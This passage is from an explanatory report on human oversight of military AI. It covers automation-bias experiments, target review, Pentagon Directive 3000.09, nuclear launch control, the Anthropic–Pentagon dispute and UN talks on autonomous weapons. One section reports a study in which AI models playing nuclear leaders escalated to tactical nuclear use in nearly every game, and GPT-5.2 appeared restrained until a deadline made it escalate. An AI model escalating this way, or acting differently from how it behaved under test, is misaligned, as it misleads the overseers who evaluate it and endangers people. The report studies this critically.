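Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about it were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also affected whether participants changed their answers.

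This finding complicates the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026, which aims to give all of its roughly three million soldiers and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models, as The Jerusalem Post reports. If soldiers behave like the people in this study, a short introductory course could bring many of them to the level of knowledge at which they trust AI most. However, the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes in the study could not cause deaths.

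Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tried to make the stakes feel more real. In two experiments with more than 500 people in all, participants briefly saw pictures of people marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them was marked and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, which made them much less accurate. Changing one's mind after a glimpse of a picture can be reasonable, since another observer may have seen more, but the participants made the mistake of assuming without evidence that the robot was competent.

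Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right. Half also had an automatic aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those with only the instruments noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

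Professional experience helps only to a limited extent. Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator that displayed a false engine fire warning while the other indicators remained normal. All the pilots who received the warning shut the engine down. Two thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared, much as the crew of USS Vincennes remembered a descent that their ship had not recorded.

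Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of experience more precisely. In their study, 27 radiologists sorted 50 breast X-rays into standard categories with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
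|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups would have scored equally well in a test that used only correct suggestions. Even the most experienced radiologists, who unlike Patriot crews were not under fire, were wrong more than half the time when the supposed AI was wrong.

Some studies find that people do not defer to machines more than to other people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants decided on teachers' contracts after reading a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. People may therefore defer to confident advice in general. This is little reassurance about target lists, because a reviewer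 who defers equally to a colleague and a computer still misses the errors of both.

A review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but somewhat worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person to a good system, or a system to a good analyst, therefore does not reliably improve the results. Most of the experiments were on civilian tasks, and few published experiments have involved serving soldiers, so this research does not show what share of bad targets a military reviewer would catch.

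### What makes a review real

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Approval does not protect against a wrong target if the person giving it has no way to discover the error.

If a proper check of a target takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. Ten analysts working one shift would have less than five minutes per target. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, even though the army knew that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong. Planners can save time during a war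 by reviewing fixed sites beforehand, as Central Command did to some extent, but those reviews go out of date and have to be repeated.

More time helps reviewers little if they have only the data that the machine used. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets are civilian buildings listed because of old database entries. A hundred people who compare the target list with the database will find none of them, while a single analyst who can recognise 80 per cent of such buildings from recent pictures and local maps will find eight. For the Chinese ship, reviewers would have needed the original manifest and intercepts, and preferably a source that the chatbot had not used. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested pairs of people on the same automated task and found that a second crew member did not reduce errors, presumably because both relied on the same aid.

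Reviewers also need to see how uncertain a conclusion is and how old its evidence is. A target entry could show the date of its newest picture and when someone last confirmed the building's use. An intelligence report could mark the sentences a chatbot contributed. In a simulated combat task with 24 participants, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) found that people relied on an identification aid more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was.

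However, a confidence score produced by the system itself can be worse for reviewers than no score. An experimental Air Force targeting system was right only about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021 while rating its confidence at 90 per cent, according to Military Times. The same article gives Maven's accuracy at recognising objects as roughly 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier and are not evidence about Minab, where recognition was probably not the problem, but reviewers should have figures like these for the current version.

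The order in which people and software make their judgments also matters. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's advice, for instance by having them decide for themselves first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simply adding explanations did, but participants liked them least. A military under pressure to act quickly would probably dislike them too, because they use up some of the time that the software saves.

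A reviewer must be able to stop a strike. The CIA officer who doubted the target in Belgrade was right, but he could not stop the attack. Stanislav Petrov could at least report directly to his superiors that the alarm was false. A targeting analyst needs a similar route to the commander, and should not have to prove that a building is a school to get it removed from the list. Albergotti worries that reviewers will give in to pressure to approve targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Commanders with that goal would see every refusal as lost output.

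Staffing shows how seriously an organisation takes these conditions. In February 2026, the month the war began, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Bloomberg's account of the Minab inquiry also lists staff cuts among the causes.

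Commanders could test whether their reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and counting how many the screeners notice. A targeting staff could add known schools and clinics to a practice list, under plausible but outdated entries, and count how many its reviewers reject at wartime speed. If they rejected 6 out of 20, their approval of the real list would be very weak evidence that its targets were correct, however many people had signed it.

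## Rules that require human judgement over weapons

American policy does not require a person to approve every target a weapon attacks. The main rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires only that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that the directive always keeps a human in the loop, but its text contains no such requirement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had corrected the same mistake years earlier and noted that the policy does not ban autonomous weapons.

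The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. The January 2023 version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again, so some of the 2023 provisions may have changed.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

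The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can stop it. In their automatic modes, Phalanx and Patriot are therefore autonomous weapons of a kind the directive calls "operator-supervised".

With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of a certain model. Software may do nearly everything else, including finding possible targets, timing the shot and steering the missile. A drone that follows a tank its pilot has selected is semi-autonomous even if jamming then cuts the link. The Molniya that flew to Zaporizhzhia would count as autonomous if the Ukrainian investigators are right, because people chose the petrol station but left the software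 to find a propane tank there.

A weapon's classification depends partly on how the military intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without the required approval, but technically the switch may take only a change of settings.

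### What "appropriate" human judgement demands

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. It said people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and do not need to control it manually.

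A commander might send a weapon to destroy any air defence radar it finds in a 20-kilometre square during the next two hours. This could satisfy the directive if the commander has good intelligence about the area. If a rule required a person to approve each shot, an operator would have to look at every radar before the weapon attacked it. The operator might then notice that somebody had moved a radar next to a hospital after the commander sent the weapon, a change the commander could only have anticipated.

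Other provisions make the phrase less vague. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The armed services must certify that operators are properly trained.

Critics consider this inadequate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed an opportunity to clarify the phrase. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. In a letter to the committees writing the annual defence bill, ARI (2026) asked for a law requiring a human operator to make the decision to use lethal force.

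The phrase is deliberately vague because the same directive has to cover a gun with five seconds to react and a bomber with hours. CNAS (2023) calls it a centrepiece of the American position at the UN, which helps explain why the Pentagon did not change it in 2023. But a commander cannot tell from the wording what would break the rule, and an investigator would find it hard to show afterwards that anyone had broken it.

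### Testing, review and exemptions

The directive's testing requirements address several of the failures described earlier. Engineers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for behaviour nobody anticipated, and test again after changing the software. They must also show they can reprogram the weapon quickly. This requirement would have helped the army that lost track of four scattering aircraft, because its repair took days.

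Testers are supposed to provide "sufficient confidence", but the directive gives no figure, and high confidence in a very low error rate takes an enormous number of tests. If a weapon makes a serious error with probability $p$ in each test, the chance of $n$ independent tests without one is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $p$, testers need

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \quad\text{or roughly}\quad n \geq \frac{3}{p}$$

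Showing that an error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without an error. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition flights in 2003. To show in advance that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without a loss, 50% more than the coalition made in the month of fighting. Simulations can supply that many tests, but they include only situations that somebody thought of.

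Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces put them into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

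Several kinds of weapon skip this review, though not the testing:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that they target equipment rather than people.
- Supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way.
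- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

The second exemption covers the ordinary uses of Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis. It makes sense for incoming missiles, since a review in Washington cannot give a ship's crew more time. But the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms counts aircraft, even crewed ones, as equipment, so the exemption covers the kind of weapon that has most often shot down friendly aircraft.

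A national missile shield such as Golden Dome fits the exemption less well, because it would defend a country rather than a base or a ship. An automatic mode for its orbiting interceptors would probably need the full review, unless the deputy defence secretary waived the review for urgent military need.

The review may have had little effect. Breaking Defense reports that by 2019, seven years after the first directive, no weapon had needed a review. The rule could have discouraged risky designs, nobody may have had a suitable weapon ready, or the exemptions may have covered everything the military services wanted. Michael Horowitz, then the responsible Pentagon official, said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not apply to early research.

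### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. The United States had already made a more specific commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

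The joint statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections, and does not define "control". It would clearly rule out the fully automated retaliation that a Soviet official proposed in 1985, but an officer turning a key because a light comes on might count as control. The statement also covers only the decision to launch, so leaders may still act on a warning produced by a computer. Russia, which has the Perimeter system, did not take part.

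A later American government could abandon the policy. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would make part of it law. The bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026).

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Human control of the launch would not stop leaders from asking an AI model for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all.

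On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action that could differ from it. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or surrendered. Accidental escalation occurred in 18 games.

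GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and it won none of them. When it knew that the game would end at a set time, it escalated sharply and won about three quarters. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was. This is the most useful result because a missile warning always comes with a deadline.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the deadline result rests on even fewer. Payne did not have people play the same games, and the models may have treated the simulated crisis as a game to win. All three companies have since released newer models, which could behave better or worse. But the study shows that a model's restraint can depend on a detail of the scenario, which is a good reason to keep such a model away from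 decisions about nuclear strikes until somebody understands why.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute over whether AI models are reliable enough for weapons became public early in 2026. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

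Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. The day before Trump's order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be vital for defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

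Amodei published no error rates for Claude in selecting targets, so his claim rested on the company's general knowledge of its models. The claim is still plausible. Weeks later, a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, even though it had far more time and written evidence than a drone would have.

The two sides disagreed mostly about who should decide when a model is good enough. A supplier knows how its model fails, while the Pentagon knows the weapon, the enemy and the mission. Directive 3000.09 gives the decision to Pentagon officials, which is reasonable if they test the weapon properly and have the supplier's evidence. But the Pentagon can change the directive or waive the review, and Anthropic's restriction would have remained even then. However, a supplier that can withdraw its model during a war creates a new way for a weapon to fail. The June memorandum addresses this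 by requiring that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of experts adopted a report with elements of a possible agreement. A speaker in a United Nations transcript says they did so "without prejudging its nature", meaning they left open whether the agreement would be a treaty.

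The convention's members reached a compromise in Geneva early on 21 November. It bans nothing for now, but members will spend two years developing rules, which "could be legally binding, but could also be optional", according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names those two countries. The Science Diplomat reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Because the convention works by consensus, a few governments can delay all the others.

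Many others want to go further. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In 2025, 156 states supported a General Assembly resolution that called for completing this text with a view to negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against it. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the president of the Red Cross called for a legally binding agreement in August 2026.

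China's position is less clear. In a 2022 paper it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as, among other things, operating without human intervention at any stage and being impossible to stop once started. A country could avoid such a ban by adding a way to stop the weapon. Campaigners favour a wider agreement that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

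### The case for approving every shot

Rules written in advance cover only the situations their writers imagined, but a person looking at a target may notice something the writers did not foresee. Even Captain Rogers of USS Vincennes held his fire at first, although the rule he had announced called for him to shoot.

People can also stop a weapon from repeating an error. Suppose a missile battery has a fault that makes friendly aircraft look hostile, and after each wrong shot its crew has an even chance of realising the mistake before the next. The crew would fire two wrong shots on average, while an unsupervised battery with 32 missiles could fire all of them. This is a strong argument against weapons that nobody can stop once activated, but a weaker one for requiring a person to approve every shot, because a supervisor with a stop button could also stop the firing if the shots were far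 enough apart.

The other main argument for requiring human judgement is accountability. If an operator approves an attack, investigators know whose decision to examine, whereas responsibility for an autonomous attack may be spread among programmers, testers and commanders. But approval has often failed to produce accountability. The US military disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, or for the F/A-18 that a Patriot shot down in 2003. In both cases the defence was that people had acted reasonably on information from the system or their colleagues. A rule requiring approval makes the operator answerable only if it also requires the operator to check the evidence first.

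### The case against

A ship's crew cannot approve shots at a missile that is five seconds away, and almost nobody proposes requiring this. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which advocates stricter rules, would give people a minimum time to decide but allow fully autonomous attacks as exceptions tailored to a mission. Speed therefore justifies an exception for defence against incoming missiles, but not for attacks on buildings, and usually not for defence against aircraft that take minutes to arrive.

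If a rule requires human approval for an attack, a drone that loses its link before finding a target must turn back or crash, so an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link with a radio transmitter. This is a serious disadvantage for a country that depends on drones because it is short of soldiers, although it affects only drones that have to search for targets alone.

A more fundamental objection is human error. If people approve most of what a machine proposes, the rule adds delay but little safety, and it may encourage engineers to tolerate a poor classifier because they expect an operator to catch its mistakes. ARI also argues that brittleness is a design problem and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed by the time a system enters service. It wants suppliers to disclose known failure modes before they get a contract. Patriot crews lacked such information in 2003.

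Finally, rivals may not comply with these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* mentions the view that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Compliance would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that does not, because the difference can be in its software.

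This is the strongest objection to a treaty, but a much weaker one to a country restricting its own weapons. An unreliable weapon is a military disadvantage even if the enemy has one too, as the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot in 2003 showed. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how its new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that after such an incident allies might also deny American forces the use of their bases or airspace. If allies would react that way, an enemy would have a reason to provoke a friendly fire incident.

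### Which failures the rules would have prevented

The table applies each rule to the earlier cases as if it had been in force and people had followed it.

| Failure | Approval of every shot | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | No, the captain approved the shot | Perhaps, with a display that showed the aircraft climbing |
| Scud at Dhahran, 1991 | No, the battery failed to fire | Perhaps, if testers had run a battery for days |
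| British Tornado, 2003 | Probably not, since the crew seem to have fired | Perhaps, with narrower criteria and better training |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Only if the operator had doubted the false track | Perhaps, with controls that made clear what "ready" would do |
| Navy F/A-18, 2024 | No, the captain approved the shot | No, it was already in force |
| School in Minab, 2026 | No, people approved the strike | No, the error was in a target list |
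| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Perhaps, if an operator had seen the people and turned away | Perhaps, with tests of flight near buildings |

An approval rule does worse on this list than its supporters might expect, partly because people had already approved most of these shots and partly because the list leaves out the mistakes that approval prevented, which seldom become public. The directive's possible successes come from its requirements for testing, controls and training, not from the phrase about human judgement. Even these successes are uncertain. The directive requires weapons to give operators clear feedback on the state of the system, but in the 2024 loss Gettysburg's sailors did not know that their IFF was failing.

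The nuclear statement would have ruled out an automatic launch, which could have turned the false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 into a war, but it would not have prevented the warnings themselves. It also would not have kept the American bomber crews from starting their engines, because that was not a decision to use nuclear weapons. Anthropic's restriction applies to weapons that act without a person's approval, so it would not have saved the school in Minab, even though Claude was part of Maven.

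Congress has considered a rule that comes closer to the Minab case. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Maven's suggestions might then have to pass tests like those for a weapon. Such tests might have saved the school if they compared a sample of entries in Maven's database with current maps, but they would have missed the error if they measured only how well Maven ranked the targets.
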